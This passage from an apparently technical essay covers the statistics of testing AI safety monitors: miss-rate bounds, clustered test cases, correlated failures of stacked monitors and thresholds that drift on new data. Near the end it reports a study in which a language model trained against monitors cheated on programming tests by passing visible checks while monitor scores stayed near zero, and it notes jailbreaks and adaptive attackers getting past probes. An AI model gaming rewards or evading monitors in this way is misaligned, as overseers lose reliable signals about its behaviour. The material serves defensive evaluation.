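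*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends priors that use the available information, partly because different "uninformative" priors can lead to conflicting advice. It also warns that cautious 95% bounds can cause problems in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly criticizes the rule of three because its pessimism compounds when someone combines several probabilities. A developer who multiplies an upper bound on the base rate by an upper bound on the miss rate will usually get a figure for undetected harm that is more cautious than either bound was meant to be. The figure works as a worst-case limit, but it is misleading as a best estimate or for comparing systems.

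Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why prior evidence rarely closes a large gap. Their main example is the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. For an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate, the probability that a program will run for another t hours without failing, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

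t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To establish a 50% chance of lasting a billion hours, the test would have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure. Similarly, if all miss rates were equally plausible before the test, a monitor that has caught 299 harmful cases without a miss has a 50% chance of catching all of the next 300. The service with 10 harmful conversations a day would receive those 300 in a month.

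A strong enough prior would shorten the test, but the conclusion would then come mostly from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who wants to conclude that the typical time to failure is a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must almost believe it before testing begins. A good record with similar products doesn't justify that belief. If a company's method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and the company began with no view about the method, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is only 11/12, or 92%.

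Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns too, because testing tends to reveal the most frequent ones first. In data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 289 to 1,054, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364.

These arguments are strongest for requirements far beyond what anyone can test, which many monitors don't face. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes 299 independent harmful cases, which is expensive but possible. Littlewood and Strigini also suggest designing the larger system so that no single piece of software has to be extremely reliable. Under UK guidelines for nuclear power at the time, engineers were never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and were to add separate safety mechanisms.

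AI developers could back up a monitor with a second monitor, limits on what the model can do, or human approval for dangerous actions. But they can't multiply the failure rates of two safeguards to find how often both fail, unless the failures are independent. Suppose 10% of harmful cases are hard, and each of two monitors misses half of the hard cases and none of the others. Each monitor then misses 5% of all harmful cases. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 0.25% of harmful cases. If their misses are independent only within the hard cases, both miss 2.5%, ten times as many. Littlewood and Strigini report the same problem with programs that separate teams wrote for the same task. The developer therefore has to test the monitors together, and showing that the pair misses fewer than 1 harmful case in 10,000 would still take about 30,000 harmful cases without a joint miss.

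## Correlated failures and the effective size of the test

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that the monitor's failures on different test cases are independent. Suppose a developer writes 30 harmful scenarios, such as an agent copying customer records to an outside server, and runs each one ten times to collect 300 transcripts. A monitor that doesn't recognise one of these harms may miss all ten transcripts of it. If it catches the first transcript of a scenario, it will probably catch the other nine, so those nine add little evidence.

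Results on different test cases can be correlated for several reasons. One user tends to repeat the same kind of request in the same style. Transcripts from one version of a model share its habits, so if a new version writes less about its plans, a monitor that relies on those plans may do worse on all of that version's transcripts. One incident can involve many agents doing the same thing. Kaur points out that safety benchmarks usually take their prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families, so results within a family tend to agree.

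### The design effect

The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. Kish introduced it for surveys in 1965, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). If n cases come in clusters of equal size m,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

In this section, m is the size of a cluster and μ is the miss rate. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in results that lies between clusters. It is 0 if two cases from the same cluster agree no more often than two cases from different clusters, and 1 if cases in the same cluster always agree.

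With ρ = 0.3, the 300 transcripts have a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 and count as about 81 independent ones. If the monitor catches all 300, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its miss rate at 3/81, or 3.7%, instead of 1%.

If the ten results in each scenario always agree, the test has only 30 independent cases. A monitor that misses 1% of harmful cases would then have a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of finishing the test with no misses. With 300 independent cases, it would have a 5% chance.

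Correlations in language-model data can be large. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 responses provided about as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each of its underlying rules, and the correlation within rules was about 0.90. That gives a design effect of about 40 and widens the margin of error on a model's accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Among the four closest pairs of leading models, no difference was significant at the 5% level when each rule was counted as one observation.

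Running a prompted monitor several times on the same transcript adds even less. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven language models judge ten times whether an answer matched a reference. On the balanced part of their benchmark, the correlation ρ between repeated judgements of one item was 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. With more repetitions, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so it cannot exceed two at these correlations.

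None of these figures measures how often a monitor misses related cases, so a developer has to estimate ρ from the monitor's own results. Suppose it misses 12 of the 300 transcripts, four in each of three scenarios. The variance of the miss count per scenario is 1.49, compared with about 10 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.38 if results were independent. The ratio, 3.9, estimates the design effect and implies a ρ of 0.32. If the 12 misses had fallen in 12 different scenarios, the ratio would have been 0.65, which shows no sign of clustering. The estimate of 0.32 is very uncertain because it rests on three scenarios.

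When clusters differ in size, Σm²/Σm, which gives large clusters more weight, is a better substitute for m than the average cluster size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* treats the average as a reasonable substitute, but the average understates the design effect when sizes differ a lot, because a large cluster contributes many more pairs of related cases. If 20 scenarios have 4 transcripts each and 10 have 22 each, the average is 10 but the weighted figure is 17.2. With ρ = 0.3, the effective size of the 300-transcript test is then 51 instead of 81.

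### Why the effective size is approximate

The design effect describes the spread of the measured miss rate, but the upper bound after a test with no misses depends on the probability of that result. Two monitors with the same ρ can differ in that probability. Kaur therefore calls substituting an effective size into a binomial formula a first-order heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model instead.

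In that model, each scenario has its own miss probability, which comes from a beta distribution with mean μ. Given that probability, the transcripts within a scenario are independent. The parameters of the distribution are a = μ(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − μ)(1 − ρ)/ρ, and the chance of no misses in a scenario with m transcripts is

Π (b + i)/(a + b + i), multiplied over i = 0, …, m − 1.

Raising this to the 30th power gives the chance of a clean test. The upper bound is the value of μ at which that chance falls to 5%.

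| ρ | Effective size of 300 transcripts | Upper bound from the effective size | Upper bound from the beta-binomial model |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 81 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The exact formula gives 3.6% for 81 cases, slightly below the rule of three's estimate. At ρ = 0.3, using the effective size amounts to assuming that misses always come in groups of about four. The beta-binomial model has the same correlation, but some scenarios have one miss and others nearly ten. The misses are spread over more scenarios, so a test with no misses is less likely and rules out a wider range of miss rates.

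The beta distribution is also an assumption. Suppose each scenario has a 30% chance of producing ten identical results and otherwise produces independent ones. Then ρ is again 0.3, but the bound is 1.4%. If the scenarios are independent and the true ρ is 0.3, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the bound is at most about 3.7% for any pattern of correlation within scenarios. The bound calculated from the effective size is therefore close to the worst case here.

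A test with no misses can't provide an estimate of ρ, because there are no misses to compare. The developer can take a value from development data in which the monitor missed some cases, but the correlation may differ on new scenarios. Counting scenarios instead of transcripts gives a bound that doesn't require a value for ρ. If the monitor misses nothing in 30 independent scenarios, the share of scenarios in which it would miss anything is below 9.5% with 95% confidence, and the miss rate per transcript can't exceed that share. By the same reasoning, 59 scenarios with no misses support a miss rate below 5%, however strongly results are correlated within each scenario.

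US health statisticians put effective sizes into the exact binomial interval. According to CDC's *Health, United States*, their method works well for proportions near zero and is generally conservative. When a survey finds no events, they instead use the full sample size and flag the estimate for an official to review, according to FCSM, a US federal committee on statistical methods. For the 300 transcripts, that rule would give an upper bound of 1%, which could be far too low, so a developer who copies the rule needs the review as well.

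Zhang and Martinez tested how much the choice of statistical model matters when nobody has labelled the items. They estimated false acceptance rates from the repeated judgements alone, then checked the estimates against human labels. The binomial model's 95% intervals contained the correct rate in none of 42 settings. On the balanced part of the benchmark, the beta-binomial model's intervals contained it in 19 of 21. In simulations with 250 items and ten judgements each, the beta-binomial intervals for the total error rate contained the true value 95% of the time at ρ = 0.25 but only 36% of the time at ρ = 0.9. When all ten judgements of an item agree, they amount to a single yes or no, which isn't enough to separate the error rates from the share of positive items. A release test avoids this problem because it has labels, but a few misses still aren't enough to estimate ρ well.

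### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap does not require choosing a distribution for the clusters. The developer draws 30 scenarios at random with replacement from the original 30, keeps all the transcripts of each one drawn, and calculates the miss rate. The developer repeats this several thousand times and takes the 95th percentile of the miss rates as the upper bound. *ClusterBootstrap*, which describes a software package for this method, explains that the resampling has to copy the way the data were collected. A developer who sampled scenarios therefore has to resample scenarios.

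Resampling single transcripts would make the interval too narrow. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, a paper on a blood test for pigs, reports simulations with several results per animal. When results from the same animal were strongly correlated, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals for the area under the ROC curve contained the true value only 63% to 82% of the time.

The cluster bootstrap fails when there are no misses, because every resample then has a miss rate of zero and the interval runs from zero to zero. *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* (2021) notes the same flaw in the ordinary bootstrap. If a monitor misses everything in 5% of scenarios and catches everything in the rest, a test with 30 scenarios has a 21% chance of including none of the scenarios it misses. The bootstrap would then give an upper bound of zero for a true miss rate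 of 5%.

Estimates of uncertainty are unreliable with few clusters, even when there are some misses. If all the misses come from one scenario out of 30, 36% of the resamples omit that scenario and so contain no misses. Flynn and Peters (2004), in *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials*, warn that one common version of the bootstrap is valid only with many clusters, which many cluster randomised trials did not have at the time. For a related method that calculates standard errors from cluster totals, *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% have an actual error rate of 8% to 12%.

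### Thresholds set on clustered data

Clustering also weakens the calibration set. In the earlier example with 1,000 harmless conversations, leaving four scores above the threshold gave a 2.9% chance that the true false alarm rate exceeded 1%. Suppose those conversations came from 100 users, and each user's ten conversations had almost the same score. The fifth-highest score, which sets the threshold, would then come from the highest-scoring user, so the threshold would be roughly the highest of 100 independent scores. The chance that the true false alarm rate exceeded 1% would rise to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

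Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, a preprint, derives how much clustering affects a threshold chosen this way. If the threshold is meant to have a fraction p of all scores below it, the fraction that really falls below it varies from one calibration set to another with a variance of approximately

p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ_I(p)].

The approximation improves as the number of clusters grows. ρ_I(p) is the correlation between yes-or-no results for whether each score is below the threshold. It depends on whether cases in a cluster fall on the same side of the threshold, so the correlation between the scores themselves can be misleading.

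In one of Noonan's examples, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and come in pairs. Half the pairs contain the same score twice, and the other half contain a score and its mirror image, such as 0.95 and 0.05. The two kinds of pair cancel out, so the correlation between scores is zero. But both scores are above 0.9 in 5% of pairs, compared with 1% if they were independent. The correlation between whether one score is above 0.9 and whether the other is equals 4/9, which makes the variance of the fraction of scores above 0.9 44% higher than for independent scores.

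Noonan found a similar contrast in SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. A model scored 11,873 questions about 1,204 paragraphs by how likely it was that the paragraph contained no answer. Scores for questions about the same paragraph were almost uncorrelated (−0.0026), but the correlation was 0.064 when Noonan recorded only whether each score was above or below the 90th percentile. When Noonan shuffled the questions among the paragraphs, 95% of the correlations were below 0.0074, so the 0.064 is unlikely to be due to chance. Noonan does not convert it into an effective sample size, because the paragraphs came from only 35 articles and may not be independent of each other.

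A dataset can also have a different effective size at each threshold. Noonan started with 14,041 sentences from 946 documents and scores from a program that finds names in text. Noonan then repeatedly drew samples of whole documents, each totaling about 1,000 sentences.

| Share of scores below the threshold | Correlation within documents | Effective size of about 1,000 sentences |
|---:|---:|---:|
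| 50% | 0.135 | 217 |
| 80% | 0.083 | 326 |
| 90% | 0.037 | 485 |
| 95% | 0.027 | 621 |

This decline in correlation would favour monitors, because their alarm thresholds usually lie far above the median harmless score. But it doesn't always occur. If some calibration cases are exact copies, they fall on the same side of every threshold, and the correlation does not decline. Developers should therefore estimate the correlation at the threshold they intend to use. That is hard for a 0.1% false alarm rate, because very few calibration cases exceed the threshold.

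Keeping one random conversation from each user restores independence if the users are independent. The developer can then apply the earlier calibration methods, though 95% assurance of a 1% cap requires 299 users. Sampling this way also gives light and heavy users equal weight, which can change the result. In another of Noonan's datasets, which has many rows for each question, 89.1% of rows were below a threshold, but the share was 84.1% when each question had equal weight.

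### Designing a release test around clusters

All transcripts of a scenario should go into the same set, either development or held-out. Otherwise the held-out result may be misleadingly good, which is why Gao kept all versions of a request together.

Pooling the calibration and test data and splitting them again at random makes the two sets alike, which hides any difference between them, whatever its cause. Noonan discusses a method called PASC that did this with 1,500 scores and a threshold meant to have 95% of scores below it. Over 200 random splits, an average of 95.0% of scores fell below the threshold, but on the original test set 90.6% did. Noonan doesn't claim that clustering caused the gap.

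More transcripts of the same scenarios soon stop adding information. The next table assumes that ρ stays at 0.3.

| Scenarios | Transcripts per scenario | Total transcripts | Effective size |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 81 |
| 30 | 20 | 600 | 90 |
| 30 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 100 |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 136 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 162 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 |

Doubling the transcripts in each scenario adds 9 to the effective size, while doubling the scenarios adds 81. New scenarios cost more to write than extra transcripts cost to produce, so using several transcripts per scenario can still be worthwhile. For a fixed budget, the most precise estimate of the miss rate comes from about √[(c_s/c_t) × (1 − ρ)/ρ] transcripts per scenario, where c_s is the cost of writing a scenario and c_t is the cost of producing and labelling one transcript. If a scenario costs 16 times as much as a transcript,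 this gives about six transcripts per scenario when ρ = 0.3 and about one when ρ = 0.9.

Scenarios may themselves belong to larger clusters. If one language model wrote all 30, they may share features that make them easy for the monitor to recognise, and the developer cannot tell from the test how the monitor would handle scenarios from another source. Adding more scenarios from the same model doesn't solve this. Clustering is less of a problem when the developer compares two monitors on the same transcripts, because much of the variation in difficulty between scenarios affects both monitors and cancels out.

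The developer also has to decide in advance what counts as one failure. Suppose a monitor misses ten of the 300 transcripts, all from the same scenario. The miss rate is 3.3% whether the developer counts 10 of 300 transcripts or 1 of 30 scenarios, but the 95% upper bound is 5.6% in the first case and 14.9% in the second. Dividing one missed scenario by 300 transcripts would give 0.3%, which has no clear meaning because the units differ.

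Kaur found that Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 mixed units. The card reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, but the model answered each prompt five times. If each of the four prompts produced one harmful response, the rate per response was 4 in 1,640, or 0.24%. If all five responses to each of those prompts were harmful, it was 1.2%. Users receive individual responses, but the card does not give enough information to tell which figure is closer to the actual rate per response.

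For most release criteria, the miss rate should count individual cases, since each one can do harm, and the confidence bound should allow for clusters of related cases. Counting ten related failures as one makes sense if the criterion concerns how many kinds of attack the monitor recognises. The two counts can differ greatly. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined one attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). A monitor that failed to recognise that attack could have had 700 misses counted by case, or one counted by kind of attack.

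Clusters should depend on facts the developer records before the test, such as the template, the user or the incident. Otherwise, a developer whose criterion allows five misses could respond to nine misses by arguing that seven had the same cause and should count as one. Even if that argument is correct, it is one-sided, because nobody looks for common causes among the cases the monitor caught.

### Monitors that miss the same cases

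Two monitors can also fail together on a single case. If they miss fractions μ₁ and μ₂ of harmful cases and their misses have a correlation r, both miss

μ₁μ₂ + r√[μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂(1 − μ₂)].

If two monitors each miss 10% of cases and their misses are independent, they will both miss 1% of cases. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they will both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second monitor then catches 45% of the cases the first one misses, instead of 90%.

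Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that such correlation should be expected even if the developers work separately. They studied critical systems, such as flight control, that run several programs written by different teams and take a majority vote. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that teams might write which would fail on input x. Two programs chosen independently both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

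E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the chance of joint failure under independence. The second is the variance in how hard the inputs are, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. In the earlier example of two monitors that each missed half of the hard cases and none of the others, this variance was 2.25 percentage points, the gap between the 0.25% joint failure rate expected under independence and the actual rate of 2.5%.

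Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how much inputs vary in difficulty, so they assumed a distribution. In their example, a program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take 5 programs if failures were independent, but 17 under their assumptions.

A majority vote can even do worse than a single monitor. Suppose 10% of harmful cases are hard, each missed by 60% of the monitors a company might build, and no monitor misses the rest. A single monitor then misses 6% of harmful cases, a majority vote of three misses 6.5%, and a majority vote of very many misses close to 10%, which is nearly all the hard cases. Raising an alarm when any of the three flags a case would cut the miss rate to 2.2%, but the false alarm rate could be up to three times as high. Correlated false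 alarms make that increase smaller, because monitors that flag the same harmless cases add fewer new false alarms.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and those that share a developer or architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but majority voting gives no way to tell which one. These were exam questions, so the results are only indirect evidence about monitors.

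*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes a closer test, in which one adaptive attacker tried to get past seven layers of defence around a single model. Failures were positively correlated, at 0.30 to 0.75, in all 15 pairs of layers the researchers could measure. Almost all of these correlations disappeared when the researchers grouped the attacks by difficulty, which is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. In the paper's own tests, judges from different vendors also shared errors, so buying the second monitor from another company doesn't make it independent.

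Correlations between pairs of monitors don't determine how often three or more fail together, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes, citing a proof by Chen. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of cases and each pair jointly misses 2%. All three could miss the same 2%, or there could be no case that all three miss. The developer therefore has to count the cases that every monitor misses.

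*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which extends Eckhardt and Lee's model, shows that different development methods can make simultaneous failures less likely. The best monitor to add to an existing one may therefore have a higher miss rate than the alternatives. If the first monitor misses 10% of harmful cases and a second independently misses 15%, the pair misses 1.5%. If the second misses 10% but its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first monitor's, the pair misses 5.5%. The developer can compare such pairs on development data, then freeze the chosen pair and test it as one monitor.

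## Frozen thresholds on data unlike the development data

An alarm threshold that keeps false alarms within a cap on development data can let them exceed it on other data, even if the monitor ranks harmful cases above harmless ones as well as before. The threshold is fixed, but longer conversations, another language or a new group of users could each push the scores of many harmless cases past it. The calibration methods described earlier don't prevent this, because they assume that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases.

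The earlier monitor's scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 for harmless conversations and 4 for harmful ones. Its threshold of 3.09 keeps false alarms to 0.1%. Suppose the service begins to accept much longer conversations, and the extra length moves every score up or down by 1.

| Scores | Mean, harmless | Mean, harmful | AUROC | False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Miss rate |
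|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| As in development | 0 | 4 | 0.998 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 18% |
| All higher by 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.998 | 1.8% | 18,300 | 3% |
| All lower by 1 | −1 | 3 | 0.998 | 0.002% | 22 | 54% |

The AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the scores. After the upward shift, reviewers get 18 times as many false alarms and will soon notice. After the downward shift, the miss rate triples, but false alarms nearly disappear, so the monitor may seem to have improved. In both cases the developer could restore the original error rates by moving the threshold by 1. If the longer conversations had instead scrambled the order of the scores, no threshold would restore those rates.

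### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues designed their test of cyberattack probes to expose this problem. They set each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions, such as how a well-known breach happened. The validation data contained only short attack requests and short ordinary prompts unrelated to coding, so the weight of 2 applied only when they calculated the error on the test data.

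They deliberately made the test data different from the development data to avoid tuning thresholds to the kind of data in the test. All the short ordinary prompts in the test involved coding. The test also included conversations of several turns, known jailbreaks (tricks that get requests past a model's safeguards) and attack requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Another set had very long prompts, mostly source code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

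| Monitor | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks | Weighted test error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0% | 38.14% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
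| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |

The two large failures probably come from how each probe combines its token scores. A MultiMax probe has several detectors, called heads, and adds up the highest token score from each. If a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of a very high score, and tokens are independent, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of containing one, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. An attention probe takes a weighted average over all tokens, so it can miss a short attack in a long prompt. A 100-token request makes up only about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt. A simpler probe that weighted all tokens equally missed 99% of the long attacks. The selected probe averages scores within windows of 10 tokens and uses the highest average.

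These error rates were measured at only one threshold, so they aren't enough to tell whether a different one would have helped. The 20-head probe caught every long attack, so a higher threshold might have removed most of its false alarms. But the harmless long prompts might have scored as high as the attacks. Monitors without a threshold can also do worse on long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which answered only yes or no, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones. Training the attention probe on long prompts fixed most of its problem with them, at 22 times the training cost.

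The weighted test error barely reflects the attention probe's failure on long attacks. Missing 88% of them added only about 1.5 points to the probe's total, leaving it less than a point above the selected probe's. The published totals match the published error rates only if each miss rate has a weight of 2 instead of 5. With a weight of 5, the selected probe's total would be about 4.2%. The researchers may have normalised the weights without showing this in their formula. A developer who bases a release decision on such a total needs to freeze the exact calculation.

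The selected probe's other results varied just as widely. It flagged 6.7% of short harmless security questions and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn security conversations. It missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of the rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose this probe partly for its results on the test data, so its figures may be slightly optimistic.

They also warn that many of their results have large error bars, that the methods' apparent order could be due to chance, and that they can't recommend a single design. The error bars for the probes measure how much the result would vary if someone trained another 100 versions and picked the best, while those for the prompted models measure the noise from a finite test set. Someone deciding whether to release one frozen probe needs to know the test-set noise, and some of the test sets were small. The published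 rates for harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so the selected probe probably flagged 7 of 61, which gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 22%. The 17,108 test jailbreaks were variants of fewer than 1,000 requests, so they carry less information than 17,108 independent requests would.

Even the benefit of choosing among 100 training seeds carried over only partly to the test data. On average, the seed with the lowest validation error had a test error 0.8 points below the median seed's, but for one design it did slightly worse than the median. The researchers also raised the weight on misses from 1 to 5 because the original weight led to very high miss rates. For the selected probe, this cut misses on short attacks from 17% to 9% and raised false alarms on short ordinary prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%. If they saw the high miss rates in test data, the new weight was another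 choice based on test results.

### Thresholds for unknown threats

A developer might hope to prepare a threshold for unfamiliar data by including many kinds of attack in the calibration set. In earlier work on image classifiers, Dang and colleagues found that this did not reliably help. They tested 24 monitors that try to catch a classifier's mistakes. The nine threats included objects the classifier had never seen, blurred images and images altered to fool it. For each threat, the researchers chose thresholds on four datasets:

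- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and the threat in question
- ordinary images and the other eight threats
- ordinary images and all nine threats

Thresholds worked best when the dataset used to set them contained only ordinary images and the threat in question. Adding the other eight threats diluted the information about that threat so much that the results were statistically indistinguishable from leaving it out.

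When the threat was unknown, using the other eight threats to set the threshold helped if Dang and colleagues maximised F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, after balancing the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions. It hurt if they maximised the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity. Maximising the geometric mean on ordinary images alone was the better choice overall for an unknown threat. In one example they examined, the other threats spread the scores so widely that maximising F1 set the threshold too low for the threat being tested, while maximising the geometric mean set it too high.

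Their statistical tests compared ranks, so they show which approach tended to perform better but not by how much. The finding also matters less for a threshold that only caps false alarms, because that threshold depends only on harmless cases and adding attacks to the calibration set would not move it. The developer would still need to know the attacks to estimate the miss rate.

### The Epic sepsis model

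Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model from the software company Epic that scores patients every 15 minutes for risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on about 38,500 stays at their hospital in 2018 and 2019. The hospital used a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. At that threshold the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a precision of 12%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. It missed about 1,700 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

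A different threshold would not have solved this, because the model also ranked patients poorly. Its AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap largely to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Part of the drop therefore came from testing the model on a harder and more useful prediction. AUROCs at other hospitals ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

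The COVID-19 pandemic later changed the patients while the model and threshold stayed the same. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts at a threshold of 6. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But the loss of healthier patients can't fully explain the increase, because the total number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, so many of the additional alerts may have been correct.

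The second version of Epic's sepsis model ranks patients better, but the same threshold still catches different shares of sepsis cases at different health systems. In Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, four health systems had each adjusted the model to their own past patients before using it. AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%. The study recommends that each institution validate the model locally.

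### Data that change because of the monitor

A monitor can also alter the data it scores. Users may reword requests it blocks, and a developer may train a model to avoid triggering it. The held-out data for a confirmatory test usually predate these changes.

In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) tested monitors before and after using them in training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on programming tasks in which it could earn a reward by passing a visible test without solving the problem. Hidden tests showed whether it had cheated. Before using a monitor in training, Zhou and Tao required it to reach an AUROC of at least 0.65, with a lower confidence bound above 0.5, on 256 answers from a model trained without a monitor.

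Three monitors passed this gate. One was an activation probe. The other two cut off the model's reasoning early, one at five points and the other at a single point, and checked whether the model would already give its final answer, which can be a sign of a shortcut. A fourth monitor, a prompted language model, failed with an AUROC of 0.505. Zhou and Tao then trained three models against each successful monitor, lowering the reward when the monitor's score was high.

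| Monitor used in training | AUROC at the gate | Share of final answers that cheated, by run |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 98% |
| Activation probe | 0.775 | 95%, 97%, 96% |
| Five cut-off points | 0.751 | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| One cut-off point | 0.732 | 93%, 13%, 9% |

In all six runs with the cut-off monitors, the median score at the end was zero, whether the model cheated in 9% of its answers or 94%. A developer who looked only at the scores would have judged all six runs a success. The study shows that low scores can accompany frequent cheating, but three runs per monitor are too few to establish how often this happens or which of these monitors works best.

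The probe failed for a different reason. At the gate, it read the model's activations at the end of the code, but during training it read them after an added exchange that asked the model whether it had answered truthfully. Its score at that position was close to zero from the first recorded step, so it had almost no influence on training. The gate result did not apply to the probe in its new position, just as a confirmatory test does not apply to a monitor after its preprocessing changes.

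The gate tested only how well each monitor ranked answers, without an alarm threshold. A stricter gate with a frozen threshold would still have used answers from before the monitor affected the model. Once a developer trains on a monitor's score, the earlier test is no longer good evidence about the trained model. Zhou and Tao could detect the cheating because they had kept the hidden tests out of the reward.

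Attackers create a similar problem without any training. The selected Gemini probe missed 2.4% of jailbreaks from an existing list but 42% of the newly rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. A developer can include such attackers in the confirmatory test by letting them work against the frozen monitor. The result depends on their skill and how many attempts they get, so the developer should fix both beforehand.

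### How each remedy changes the claim

A confirmatory test supports a claim about one monitor and one threshold on cases like the held-out ones. To prepare for other cases, a developer can test more kinds of cases, add a margin to the threshold, adjust the threshold to the data by a fixed rule, or watch for signs that the data have changed. The next table shows the effect of the margin and the fixed rule in the normal-distribution example. Each entry gives the false alarm rate, then the miss rate.

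| Change in scores | Threshold stays at 3.09 | Threshold of 4.09, with a margin | Threshold recalibrated to 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.1%, 18% | 0.002%, 54% | 0.1%, 18% |
| All higher by 1 | 1.8%, 3% | 0.1%, 18% | 0.1%, 18% |
| Only harmless scores higher by 1 | 1.8%, 18% | 0.1%, 54% | 0.1%, 54% |
| Only harmful scores lower by 1 | 0.1%, 54% | 0.002%, 86% | 0.1%, 54% |

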